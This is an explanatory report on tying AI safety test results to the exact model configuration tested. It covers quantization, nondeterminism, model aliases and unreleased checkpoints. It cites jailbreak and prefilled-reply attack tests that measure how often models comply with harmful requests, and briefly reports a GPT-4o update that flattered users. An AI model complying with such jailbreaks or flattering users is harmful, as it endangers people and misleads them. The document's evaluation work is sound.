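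A matching hash shows that two files are identical, but it doesn't show how the model behaves, and a different hash doesn't show how much the behaviour differs. Kaya added the rounding errors of two 4-bit models to the 16-bit originals. The resulting files were quite different from the 4-bit ones, but the first token of the reply matched on 100% of prompts for one model and 99.5% for the other. Identical weights can also behave differently, refusing a request under one system prompt and answering it under another. Outsiders can't compute the hash of a hosted model, so without something like hardware attestation they have to trust the provider that the file in the record is the one in use.

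A hash also doesn't show who produced a file. To help establish that, a developer can sign the manifest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed it and that it hasn't changed since. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models in April 2025. A signature on the weights doesn't connect them to any test, so it makes sense to sign the whole baseline record as well.

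A bill of materials is a list of a product's components, an idea software engineers borrowed from manufacturing. According to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025), the main software formats include SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP. Both are international standards, but the paper argues that existing software standards don't fully capture AI systems, which also contain models and datasets. Researchers are still developing versions for AI. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) extends CycloneDX with fields that include SHA-256 hashes of the model file and its outputs. Its framework covers data, models, software, hardware, people and organisations, and deployment.

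Such a list would be a good starting point for a baseline record, and so would the EU's documentation form for general-purpose models. Someone would still have to add the settings used in the test, such as the reasoning effort and the score at which a classifier blocks a request, because systems with the same components but different settings can have quite different refusal rates.

### How lower precision affects refusals

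Quantization stores a model's weights at lower precision. Developers usually release weights at 16 bits each. A 4-bit copy rounds each weight to one of sixteen values and takes up about a quarter of the space, so it is cheaper to run and may fit on a laptop. People often check that such a copy still writes good text, then assume it still refuses the same requests as the original.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested this assumption on 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In ten combinations, refusals of harmful requests fell by between 11 and 68 percentage points, while a standard measure of text quality fell by about 2 points at most. Refusals fell most in a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 1B, whose quality score rose. In the 8-bit copies, refusals changed by less than 3 points. Language models did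 all the judging, though adding a second judge model didn't change which combinations counted as dangerous.

Quantization doesn't always weaken refusals, although *Q-resafe* (2025) reported that every method it tested made models less safe. Kaya specified the main tests in advance, then compared three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their quantized copies. On 400 jailbreak prompts, the original Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% and the 4-bit copy with 34.8%. The copy also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it wasn't better at recognising harm. Quantization had the opposite effect on Qwen2.5 3B in a different test, where Kaya filled in the first eight tokens of a compliant reply. The original continued into harmful content 18.0% of the time and the 4-bit copy 24.2%, as scored by the judge model. The third model showed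 no significant change in either test.

Kaya then checked whether any disturbance of the same size would have had the same effect. Shuffled rounding errors and random noise sometimes raised the two models' compliance and sometimes lowered it, with an average change close to zero, so the original shifts depended on the particular errors the conversion introduced. Halving Llama's rounding errors left its predictions of ordinary text almost unchanged but still cut compliance by 5.8 points. A routine quality check would probably miss such a change.

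The model name and quantization method aren't enough to identify a copy. When Kadadekar tested a copy of Llama 3.2 3B made with AWQ, a popular 4-bit method, its refusal rate fell by 23 points. Kaya made an AWQ copy of the same model, and its compliance with jailbreak prompts rose by only 1 point, which was not significant. The tests used different prompts, so the copies may not account for the whole difference. Still, a reader who knows only "Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ" can't tell which result to expect. The record should include the hash of the quantized file, and the developer has to test that file.

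Quantizing models to 8 bits has mostly changed their safety results only slightly. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports that an 8-bit format moved the share of safe answers by less than a point in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Reflection tested all three versions of Beam and found that they refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests at 16 bits, 89.7% at 8 bits and 88.5% at 4 bits. This is some evidence that a large model can keep its refusal rate at 4 bits, especially if the developer quantizes only some layers. But these figures combine every harm area, so a fall in one area could cancel out a rise in another.

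The serving software can also reduce the precision of the cache, where a model keeps intermediate results from earlier in the conversation. This doesn't change the weight file or its hash. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), a 3-bit cache cut DeepSeek-7B's refusal rate on 320 harmful prompts from 51.9% to 32.8%, but raised that of Llama 3.1 8B from 65.3% to 76.6%. The record should therefore list the precision of the cache separately from that of the weights.

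### Why the same weights give different answers

Most chat systems choose each token partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. A tester can remove this randomness by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software always pick the most likely token, or can repeat the same random choices by fixing the seed of the random-number generator. On a busy server, these steps usually aren't enough to make results reproducible, though *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes that people commonly assume they are.

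Computers round after each step of a sum, so the order of the steps can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1000, 4 and 4. From left to right, 1000 + 4 = 1004, which rounds to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1000 + 8 = 1008, which rounds to 1010. In a language model, a tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the answer may differ completely.

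Most of this variation comes from other customers' requests, not from random behavior in the chips. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test that repeats the same multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip and gets identical bits each time. But a server processes several requests together in a batch, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the size of the batch affects how the software splits up its sums. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

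Software can prevent this by always adding in the same order. According to a forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the lab ran one prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different answers with standard software, but only one with its modified version. The modified software is slower. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a later system, LLM-42, that enforces repeatable results only for the requests that need them, so the slowdown depends on the number of such requests. A provider could use such a mode for safety tests, but its customers would presumably still get the faster software, so the record should include which version the testers used.

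### Stating a tolerance

Because of this variation, a record needs to specify how far a repeated result can differ before somebody investigates. The tolerance should apply to the overall rate, because individual answers change too easily. When Kaya compared 8-bit copies with their originals, the judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts, but the changes went in both directions and the overall rate didn't differ significantly.

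To compare two versions, testers should run both on the same prompts. Let n be the number of prompts, b the number where only the new version complies, and c the number where only the old one does. Then

shift = (b − c) / n

standard error ≈ √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

For the 4-bit Llama on jailbreak prompts, n = 400, b = 13 and c = 54. The shift is −41/400, or −10.3 points, with a standard error of about 2 points. The 95% interval runs from about −14 to −6, in line with Kaya's calculation. If the same 67 verdicts had changed but split 34 to 33, the shift would have been almost zero.

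Kaya counts two versions as equivalent if the 90% interval for the shift lies entirely within ±5 points. This is stricter than finding no significant difference, which can just mean the test was too small. But the margin has to suit the claim. Five points may be fine for a refusal rate near 90%, but it is useless for a claim that a system complies with fewer than 1% of dangerous requests.

A rerun of an unchanged system needs a different tolerance. If five runs produced an average of m harmful answers and chance affects each answer independently, the difference between the next run's count and that average has a standard deviation of at most √(m + m/5). For m = 8, this is about 3.1, so a new run should nearly always produce between 2 and 14 harmful answers. A count outside this range suggests that something changed or that the record is incomplete.

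### An example: the baseline record for Model K

Model K, its developer, and every identifier and number in this record are invented. The developer offers the model through an API, under the snapshot k-2026-09-14 and the alias k-latest, and to consumers in an app called K Chat. The hashes are shortened.

| Entry | API snapshot k-2026-09-14 | K Chat 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Record | K-001, version 1; approved 11 September 2026 by the head of safety | Same |
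| Public names | k-2026-09-14; also k-latest from 14 September 2026 | "K Chat", on the website and in the mobile app |
| Weights | K-w7, 24 files; manifest hash 9f2c…a417 | Same |
| Precision | 8-bit weights, rounded from the 16-bit checkpoint at training step 412,000 (hash 41d0…7be2); 16-bit cache | Same |
| Tokenizer and template | Version 3; date fixed at 1 September 2026 for the test | Same |
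| System prompt | None; customers supply their own | Version 12, hash c85e…02d9 |
| Effort and sampling | Medium effort; temperature 0.7; at most 4,096 tokens | Same |
| Tools and harness | No tools; single questions sent by script, version 1.6 | Web search version 2, switched off; same script |
| Retrieval | None | Help pages as of 1 September 2026 |
| Classifiers | Input classifier version 3, blocks at a score of 0.80 | Input classifier version 3, intervenes at 0.60; output filter version 2 |
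| Router and fallback | All requests go to K-w7; blocked requests return an error | Flagged requests go to Model J, snapshot j-2026-03-02 |
| Serving stack | Server software 8.4, standard mode; eight B300 chips per copy | Same |
| Test method | Set T version 2: 2,000 requests for help with chemical weapons; five runs, 7–9 September 2026; judge model version 4, with human checks on 200 answers | Same |
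| Result | Complied with 34 requests per run on average (1.7%); 95% interval 1.5–2.0% | Complied with 8 per run on average (0.4%); 95% interval 0.3–0.5% |
| Tolerance for a rerun | 22 to 46 requests | 2 to 14 requests |
| Tolerance for a changed version | None set | 90% interval for the shift entirely below +0.5 points |
| Claim | None | Until 31 December 2026, complies with fewer than 1% of the requests in set T when web search is off, with 95% confidence |
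| Known gaps | Batch size not controlled; no tests with customers' system prompts | Batch size not controlled; no tests with web search on |
| Related tests outside this record | Outside testers examined the checkpoint at step 396,000 (hash e36b…91f0) in August 2026 | Same |

The configurations in the two columns use the same weights, but only K Chat meets the 1% limit. A reader can't tell why from the record, because the app differs from the API in its system prompt, classifier threshold, output filter and fallback model. To find the cause, the developer would have to change these one at a time and rerun set T after each change.

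The intervals cover only the variation between runs on set T. Users will ask for dangerous help in ways that aren't in the set, and K Chat may comply with more than 0.4% of those requests. The alias k-latest has no column because it has no configuration of its own. Before 14 September it pointed to an older snapshot, so none of these results apply to what its users received then.

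## Reading model names: aliases, dated snapshots and pinning

Few people who cite or buy a hosted model see a baseline record like Model K's. They have a name, such as claude-sonnet-4-6 or gemini-flash-latest, and have to look up what the provider promises about it. The form of the name doesn't reliably show whether the model behind it can change. A short name without a date refers to a fixed model at Anthropic but can be switched to a newer one at xAI, and Google has redirected names that contain a date.

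### What each provider promises

According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, every model ID refers to the same underlying model for as long as the ID exists, and an updated model gets a new ID. Before the Claude 4.6 generation, IDs contained a date, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. The API also accepted a shorter alias, claude-sonnet-4-5, which pointed to the most recent dated snapshot of that version. Anthropic dropped the date with the 4.6 generation, so claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot, even though it has the same format as the alias claude-sonnet-4-5.

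It is easy to confuse aliases with fixed model names. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a study of what providers disclose about changes after release, gives claude-sonnet-4-6 as an example of an alias in one passage but describes Anthropic's dateless names as immutable in another.

Anthropic promises not to update the "weights or configuration" of an existing ID, but warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change under a fixed ID. It calls the resulting differences minor, and says such updates are the most likely cause of unexpected behaviour on a stable ID. A reader who trusts Anthropic can therefore rely on the ID for a claim about weights, but not for a claim about refusals, which also depend on the classifiers.

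OpenAI's dated names, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, are snapshots, which OpenAI says let developers "lock in a specific version of the model". Its shorter names are often aliases. For example, OpenAI's *Changelog* records that on 13 January 2026 the company pointed gpt-realtime-mini at a December 2025 snapshot. The entry also names the October snapshot for customers who want to stay on it, so the change is easy to trace. For GPT-6 Astra, however, OpenAI lists only the undated gpt-6-astra under "snapshots and aliases", and the list doesn't show whether it is a snapshot or an alias.

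A name that includes a version number can also be moved to a different model. OpenAI released gpt-5.3-chat-latest on 3 March 2026 and pointed it at a newer model on 16 March. A more general alias, chat-latest, got new snapshots on 5 May, 28 May, 24 June and 6 August. Its definition also changed. Until June it pointed to the latest "Instant" model in ChatGPT, and since August it has pointed to the latest model for Plus and Pro subscribers. OpenAI recommends other models for production use.

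OpenAI also changes how models run without changing which model a name points to. In February 2026 it made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster by changing its serving software, and stated that the weights were unchanged. In March it fixed a small bug in GPT-5.4's image encoder, which converts pictures into a form the model can process, and told customers that some image tasks might improve. Someone who had tested how GPT-5.4 handles dangerous images before the fix would have reason to repeat the test.

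Google uses four kinds of names for its Gemini models: stable, preview, latest and experimental. Google says stable names point to a specific model and "usually don't change". Preview names point to models that Google may withdraw with two weeks' notice. Names with "latest" point to the newest release of a model line, which can be a preview or experimental version, and Google emails two weeks' notice before swapping the model. Google's business platform, Vertex AI, has had a different rule. According to Google's *Model versions and lifecycle*, an auto-updated alias there always points to the latest stable version.

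At xAI, a plain model name points to the latest stable version, and the same name with "-latest" added points to the latest version, stable or not. Only a name with a date stays on one release. xAI recommends the first two forms for most users, who then get new features automatically. That is reasonable for a chat app, but anyone reporting a safety result should use the dated name.

DeepSeek's current model names are deepseek-flash and deepseek-v4-pro. Its *Change Log* shows that DeepSeek has switched both kinds of name, with and without a version number, to new models, and DeepSeek tells customers there to keep using the same name to get the latest version. Abraham and Bucknall found that all nine developers they examined, including Mistral, offer dated or otherwise versioned names. Only two of the nine publish a central list showing which snapshot each alias currently points to.

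Resellers add their own names. OpenRouter passes requests on to many companies' models, and its aliases that begin with a tilde, such as ~anthropic/claude-opus-latest, point to the newest model in a family. OpenRouter also adjusts some requests to suit the new model. If a customer has switched reasoning off and the alias moves to a model that always reasons, OpenRouter turns reasoning on at the lowest available level. The same code then runs a different model with a different reasoning setting. OpenRouter rejects the request if it uses the model's concrete name instead of the alias.

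| Provider | Name | What it leads to | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 | One snapshot | Router, classifiers and sampling logic can change |
| Anthropic | claude-sonnet-4-5 | The newest snapshot of version 4.5 | Looks like the fixed names from 4.6 on |
| Anthropic | claude-sonnet-4-6 | One snapshot | Same as for the dated name |
| OpenAI | gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | One snapshot | The serving stack can change |
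| OpenAI | gpt-5.6 | gpt-5.6-sol, at its launch in July 2026 | Covers a family with three sizes |
| OpenAI | chat-latest | The newest model for paying ChatGPT users | Moves every few weeks |
| Google | gemini-3.5-flash (stable) | One model, "usually" | Google redirected this name in October 2026 |
| Google | gemini-3-pro-preview | One preview model | Google redirected this name in March 2026 |
| Google | gemini-flash-latest | The newest Flash release, previews included | May differ between Google's platforms |
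| DeepSeek | deepseek-flash, deepseek-v4-pro | The newest release behind that name | Version numbers don't prevent changes |
| Mistral | Dated or otherwise versioned names | The version in the name | Mistral's changelog for developers also lists changes to its chatbot |
| xAI | Plain name, or name with "-latest" | The latest stable version, or the latest of any kind | xAI recommends these to most users |
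| xAI | Name with a date | One release | Default settings can still change |
| OpenRouter | ~anthropic/claude-opus-latest | The newest Claude Opus model | OpenRouter may change reasoning settings |
| OpenRouter | anthropic/claude-opus-4.8 | That model | Requests may go to different hosts |

The hosting company Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash of its content and keeps old versions available, so someone who records the hash can later call the same version. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at the other providers and hosts in their sample.

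### Ten releases behind deepseek-chat

The name deepseek-chat is the best-documented case of a moving alias. Abraham and Bucknall count ten releases behind it in nineteen months, and DeepSeek's change log confirms each of them:

| Date | Model behind deepseek-chat | What DeepSeek reported |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | V2-0517 | Score on an instruction-following test up from 63.9% to 77.6% |
| 28 June 2024 | V2-0628 | Mathematics score up from 55% to 71%; better role-playing |
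| 5 September 2024 | V2.5 | Merger of the chat model and the coding model |
| 10 December 2024 | V2.5-1210 | Score on another mathematics test up from 74.8% to 82.8% |
| 26 December 2024 | V3 | A new model generation |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 | Score on a mathematics competition up from 39.6% to 59.4% |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1, non-thinking mode | One model for quick answers and for long reasoning |
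| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus, non-thinking mode | Less mixing of Chinese and English |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp, non-thinking mode | An experimental version |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2, non-thinking mode | The full release of V3.2 |

On 24 April 2026 DeepSeek reassigned the name again, to the non-thinking mode of V4-Flash, and announced that it would discontinue the name on 24 July.

The first and tenth releases were 563 days apart, so each release was replaced after about two months on average, though V3.1-Terminus lasted only a week. Some changes were too large to count as maintenance. In September 2024, for example, customers who had chosen either a chat model or a coding model began to get the same merged model. None of the entries includes a refusal rate, even though a change such as better role-playing could plausibly affect how a model handles a harmful request presented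 as fiction.

DeepSeek at least publishes a log of these moves, so anyone who knows the date of a test can look up the release. But in the entry for the January 2025 launch of its reasoning model R1, DeepSeek tells customers that they can call "DeepSeek-V3" under the name deepseek-reasoner, where it must have meant R1.

A claim about such an alias can end up attached to a model that nobody tested for it. The researcher and the company in this example are invented, but the releases and dates are real:

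1. On 15 September 2025 a researcher sends 1,000 harmful requests to deepseek-chat, and it refuses 94% of them. The name leads to V3.1.
2. DeepSeek moves the name to V3.1-Terminus on 22 September and to V3.2-Exp on 29 September.
3. On 6 October the researcher publishes the sentence "deepseek-chat refuses 94% of harmful requests." Readers who now call deepseek-chat reach a model two releases newer than the tested one.
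4. In December a company building a homework helper cites the 94% in its risk assessment. It tries deepseek-chat, gets sensible answers and launches. Its pupils are using V3.2.
5. On 24 April 2026 DeepSeek moves the name to V4-Flash. The company's software keeps working, nobody edits it, and the risk assessment still cites the 94%.
6. In July the company has to choose a new name because DeepSeek is discontinuing the old one. For many customers, this may be the first change they notice.

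The researcher's measurement was correct. Nobody in the story has measured how many of the requests V3.2 and V4-Flash refuse, and their rates may be higher or lower than 94%. If the researcher had written "deepseek-chat on 15 September 2025 (V3.1, non-thinking mode)", the company could have seen that the figure was for an older model.

DeepSeek has kept this practice under its newer names. It released deepseek-v4-flash as a preview in April 2026. On 31 July it replaced the model with one of the same size but with new post-training (the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds), and on 10 September it temporarily routed the name to V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek reported that the July model scored 76.7 on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, and that V4.1 Flash scored 88.1. Customers who kept the same name in their software were therefore moved to a model that scored considerably higher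 on a test of potentially dangerous skills.

### Dated and stable names that Google redirected

Even a model name that contains a date can be redirected to another model, though readers may be less likely to suspect this than with a name like deepseek-chat. According to Google's Gemini API changelog, the name gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 pointed to three different models in less than three months. Google released the first on 4 April 2025. On 6 May it released gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06 and announced that the March name would automatically point to the new version. On 26 June it redirected both names to the stable gemini-2.5-pro.

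Google later scheduled the March name for shutdown on 2 December 2025, 242 days after its release. The name led to the March model for only the first 32 of those days. A paper from that summer could report results for "gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25" that actually described the June model. The May redirection, unlike the June one, took effect on the day the replacement came out, so customers could never call both versions and compare them.

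The word "shutdown" can be misleading, because a model's name may keep working after the model is shut down. On 26 February 2026, Google announced that it would shut down gemini-3-pro-preview on 9 March. It did so that day, but redirected the name to gemini-3.1-pro-preview. Customers who expected an error would have kept getting answers from a newer model.

On 8 October 2026 Google also redirected two stable models. Requests to gemini-3.7-flash now go to gemini-3.8-flash, and requests to gemini-3.5-flash go to gemini-3.6-flash. Google had released 3.7 Flash eight weeks before the change, and its documentation uses gemini-3.5-flash as the example of a stable name. The earlier cases involved previews, which a provider can reasonably argue come with weaker promises.

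Google presumably redirects old names so that customers' software keeps working. For a safety claim, an error would be better, because the customer would have to choose a replacement and would have a chance to test it. On Vertex AI, a request to a retired model typically does return an error, according to Google's *model versions*.

### Backend labels under fixed names

Providers list all of these moves in their own records. They could also change other parts of the system without recording it anywhere, and for a while OpenAI's API returned some information about such changes. Each response in one of its older interfaces includes a field called system_fingerprint, a short label that, according to OpenAI's documentation, identifies the backend configuration that served the request. OpenAI advised developers to treat a change in the label as a sign that the system had changed.

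Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these labels between 11 March and 10 May 2026, 11,600 for each of six OpenAI model names. For each measurement, they sent 100 identical requests to one name, with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed. They sent every request from one US account at a fixed network address, so that nothing on their side would change the label.

| Requested name | Type | Distinct labels | Share of the most common label |
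|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | Alias | 223 | 7.2% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | Snapshot | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4o | Alias | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | Snapshot | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | Snapshot | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | Snapshot | 77 | 14.8% |

Even the steadiest name had 37 labels. The chance that two responses drawn at random from a name's sample have the same label is at most about the share of its most common label. That chance is less than 19% for gpt-4o-2024-05-13 and less than about 8% for gpt-4.1. Someone who recorded the label during a safety test and later saw a different one would therefore have learned almost nothing, because the labels would probably have differed anyway.

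Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that none of the six names is stable enough to support a safety claim. Their data show that the label can't be used to confirm that a system is unchanged, but they don't show that the weights or the model's behaviour changed. OpenAI has never published exactly what the label depends on, and a new label could come from a software update or from another group of machines running the same weights. The study did not compare the models' answers. The names probably fail the strict definition of stability, which requires an identical configuration every time, but it is still unknown whether they led to materially different configurations.

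The labels do contain some information about which snapshot is behind a name. The snapshots gpt-4o-2024-05-13 and gpt-4o-2024-11-20 shared no label with any other name in the study, while gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 labels with gpt-4o-2024-08-06. This fits OpenAI's statement that the alias pointed to the August snapshot at the time. The match is weaker for gpt-4.1, which shared 156 of its 223 labels with its dated snapshot. The other 67 may have come from the same snapshot running on machines that requests to the dated name did not reach.

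So the field was useful for finding which snapshot an alias pointed to, but not for showing that a snapshot hadn't changed. OpenAI has since deprecated the field, and its newer Responses API doesn't return it.

### How to pin a model

A fixed model name, a log and a calendar are most of what someone needs to keep a test result tied to the model that was tested.

The report should use a fixed model name if the provider offers one. The provider's naming rules and changelog both matter in choosing it, because the rules alone would have suggested that gemini-3.5-flash was a safe choice. If there is no fixed name, the report should give the alias, the exact test dates and the release that the changelog lists for those dates.

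Pinning a model should include fixing its settings, because defaults can change under the same name. In August 2026, according to xAI's *Release Notes*, the default quality setting of one of xAI's image models changed from "medium" to "auto", which at that point meant "low" for new images. Customers who had set the quality themselves were unaffected. Defaults also differ between versions. The default reasoning effort was medium for GPT-5, none for GPT-5.1 and medium again for GPT-5.5. Some settings control whether a safeguard runs. Since November 2026, DeepSeek's API has offered a check of inputs and outputs for risky content, but only for customers who switch it on.

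In July 2026 Google deprecated the parameters that control randomness in Gemini's answers, including temperature. A test protocol that relies on temperature zero may therefore not be repeatable on later models.

**The log entry for each response should include the model name returned.** It should also record the time, the platform and the name requested. OpenRouter returns the name of the concrete model that answered, so a customer can set an alert for when an alias starts pointing to a different model. OpenRouter also suggests using aliases to benchmark the latest model from each developer, which is fine as long as the results are recorded under the returned name. xAI's *Inference API* describes a list of models with a field for each model's aliases, and saving a copy of that list every day would help date a change.

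On some platforms, the model name returned with a response doesn't identify the model behind an alias. In *Gemini-flash-latest on Vertex AI*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer reported that the returned name was just the alias. The customer then sent seven prompts at temperature zero to the alias and to two known models. The alias gave answers identical to those of gemini-2.5-flash on five prompts and gemini-3-flash-preview on four. The customer concluded that the alias pointed to a third model, but the results don't establish this, because the same model can give different answers at temperature zero on a busy server. The customer would have had to send the prompts to gemini-2.5-flash twice to see how often its own answers matched.

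**The customer needs to know when a model name will be retired** and whether later requests will fail or go to another model. Notice periods vary widely. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company told customers on 2 June 2026 that several image models would shut down on 1 December, six months later. Google promises only two weeks' notice for previews. A bridging test is best run while both versions are available, which can be a short period. After Gemini 3.8 Flash was released, customers had 36 days before 3.7 Flash was redirected to it.

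### What pinning costs

A pinned model keeps its faults. If a developer fixes a jailbreak through further training, it releases the fixed model under a new name, and customers pinned to the old snapshot don't get the fix. DeepSeek's May 2025 update of its reasoning model is a milder example. DeepSeek reported that the new version invented facts much less often, and customers using the alias deepseek-reasoner got the improvement automatically. A customer pinned to the January version would have kept the old error rate.

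Following the alias has the opposite risk, because a new version can be worse than the last. OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users within four days, so users of the GPT-4o name got the correction as quickly as they had got the fault. The update would not have affected a customer on an older snapshot.

There is also a reason to leave some parts of the system unpinned. When a new attack appears, a provider can update its safety classifiers for all customers the same day, including those on old snapshots. If Anthropic froze the classifiers along with the weights, a refusal rate measured in March would be easier to rely on in June, but the classifiers would have no updates against attacks discovered since March. A dated record of classifier versions would solve much of the problem, because providers could keep updating the classifiers while readers could see which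 version a test had used.

Pinning also takes work, because each new snapshot has to be tested. A customer who postpones the tests for a year may have to rush them when the provider announces a retirement date. A small company that will never run a safety test gains little from pinning, and an alias will at least give it the developer's fixes. A hospital or an auditor should pin, test each new snapshot before moving to it, and agree in advance to move early if the provider announces a serious safety fix. Anyone who publishes a safety result should use a fixed name if there is one, since reporting a measurement, unlike running a service, doesn't require the latest fixes.

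Pinning a model name doesn't guarantee that other researchers can use the model to check a claim. On 18 September 2026, Google limited access to its Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had actively used them before. Google says that the models aren't deprecated and that it will continue to serve them until further notice. But a researcher who has never used them can no longer check a published result on gemini-2.5-pro through the API.

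## Using test results from a checkpoint that was not released

A fixed model name identifies a released model, but many of the results in system cards come from weights that customers cannot access. Often the developer kept training the model after the test and released a later checkpoint. In other cases the developer deliberately tested a version with refusals or classifiers removed, because these would have hidden what the model can do.

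When a developer deliberately removes safeguards for a test, the direction of the resulting bias is usually clear. An upper limit on capability measured this way generally also holds for the version with safeguards, as with Mythos 5 and Fable 5. When training has continued after a test, the direction is unknown without checking, because two more weeks of training may have improved the model's chemistry, its refusals or both.

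### Testing with the safeguards removed

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers should test each model with and without safety measures and report both results. They define a pre-mitigation model as one that has no safety measures and refuses nothing. A post-mitigation model has trained refusals, filters on its inputs and outputs, or both, and is the version most users reach.

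The pre-mitigation test estimates how much harm someone could do after stealing the weights, removing the refusals through further training, or finding a jailbreak. The post-mitigation test measures how well the safeguards hold up against the requests and attacks that the testers tried. Both give only a lower bound on the possible harm, since a better prompt or a new jailbreak could always turn up. Each combination of results calls for a different decision:

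| | Refuses dangerous requests reliably | Often complies with them |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous capability found** | Probably safe to offer through an API, and even to publish the weights | May be safe to release, but the refusals need work before a more capable model relies on them |
| **Dangerous capability found** | May be safe through a restricted API; the developer must protect the weights | Not safe to release in any form without stronger safeguards |

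Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with four models from 2024. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated capability with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which the released models almost never refuse. They then rewrote the questions as open requests, kept the 39 that a safety classifier labelled unsafe, and counted how often each model complied. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with 10–15%. If 60% accuracy is too dangerous, GPT-4o needs better safeguards before any release, while o1 may be acceptable to offer through an API as long as nobody steals its weights. The accuracy scores alone would not have revealed this difference. The compliance rates are rough because they come from only 39 requests, and the study presents them as an illustration.

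One objection is that a developer needs only one good argument for safety. If the model can't do the dangerous thing even without safeguards, its refusal rate hardly matters to the release decision. Bowen and colleagues reply that testing refusals still shows the developer whether they work before it has a model that depends on them. That seems right, but it is a reason to test refusals for planning purposes and doesn't weaken the argument that the model lacks the capability. Bowen and colleagues also accept that a version without refusals is itself a security risk, because a thief would want to steal that version.

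A pre-mitigation model may be a separately trained model rather than an earlier checkpoint. Developers often train helpfulness and refusals together, so there may be no point in training when the model is fully capable but doesn't yet refuse. The developer then has to train a "helpful-only" version, which has different weights from the released model. Bowen and colleagues' definition suggests checking this version on harmless subjects, where it should do at least as well as the released one. If it does worse on an ordinary chemistry exam, its failure on a weapons test is weak evidence about the released model. In their experiment with Meta's Llama 3 models, the helpful-only versions kept their accuracy on the chemistry questions and refused far less.

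Bowen and colleagues surveyed developers in early 2025 and found that few reported both kinds of result, though more do now. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports dual-use scores from before safeguards, such as 91% on a set of biology questions where the human baseline is 61%. It also reports a 0% violation rate on several thousand harmful chat requests with safeguards in place. These results would put Grok 4.20 at the bottom left of the table above. But when xAI gave the model tools and asked it to carry out malicious tasks, it violated the policy in 30% of cases, which looks more like the bottom right. A developer that reports results for both versions may therefore still need to say which use each refusal rate covers.

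Some tests cover both a helpful-only version and the fully trained model. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign by itself. The helpful-only version fell well short of the skill needed, and the fully trained model refused the tasks.

### The o1 system card

Bowen and colleagues singled out OpenAI's system card for o1 as a good precedent because it compared versions with and without safeguards. Three months earlier, other readers had criticized the same card because much of it described a checkpoint that OpenAI hadn't released.

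OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes the joint testing that the US and UK AI Safety Institutes did before the release. Readers of OpenAI's system card soon noticed that o1 scored below its predecessor, o1-preview, on several of OpenAI's own tests. The analyst Dylan Patel suspected that OpenAI had quantized the model too heavily or cut its thinking time. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon said instead that some of the tests had used an earlier checkpoint.

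Roon defended the results anyway. He wrote that the earlier checkpoint followed instructions less well and that the released o1 was better than o1-preview "in every meaningful way." He said the tests under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks, were meant to certify that a model isn't dangerous, not to show off its abilities. He also said that progress was so fast that OpenAI had to write more system cards. By releasing o1 with the risk ratings from those tests, OpenAI in effect treated the results as applying to the released model.

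Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, objected that a system card named for o1 and published on its release should have reported tests of o1. He had drafted a long analysis of the scores before he realised which version they described. On 11 December he asked OpenAI which parts of the card applied to the released model, and he had received no substantive answer two days later. He also pointed out that o1 pro, a stronger variant, didn't seem to have been tested at all.

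His main argument was that testing a weaker model can understate the risk of a stronger one. A test shows the least a model can do, but a safety decision needs an estimate of the most it can do. Roon's assurance that the released model was better than the tested one might please customers, but it is also a reason to repeat the tests for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had rated o1 low risk for cybersecurity and autonomy, and medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. If the released model was more capable in all of these areas, each rating could have been too low.

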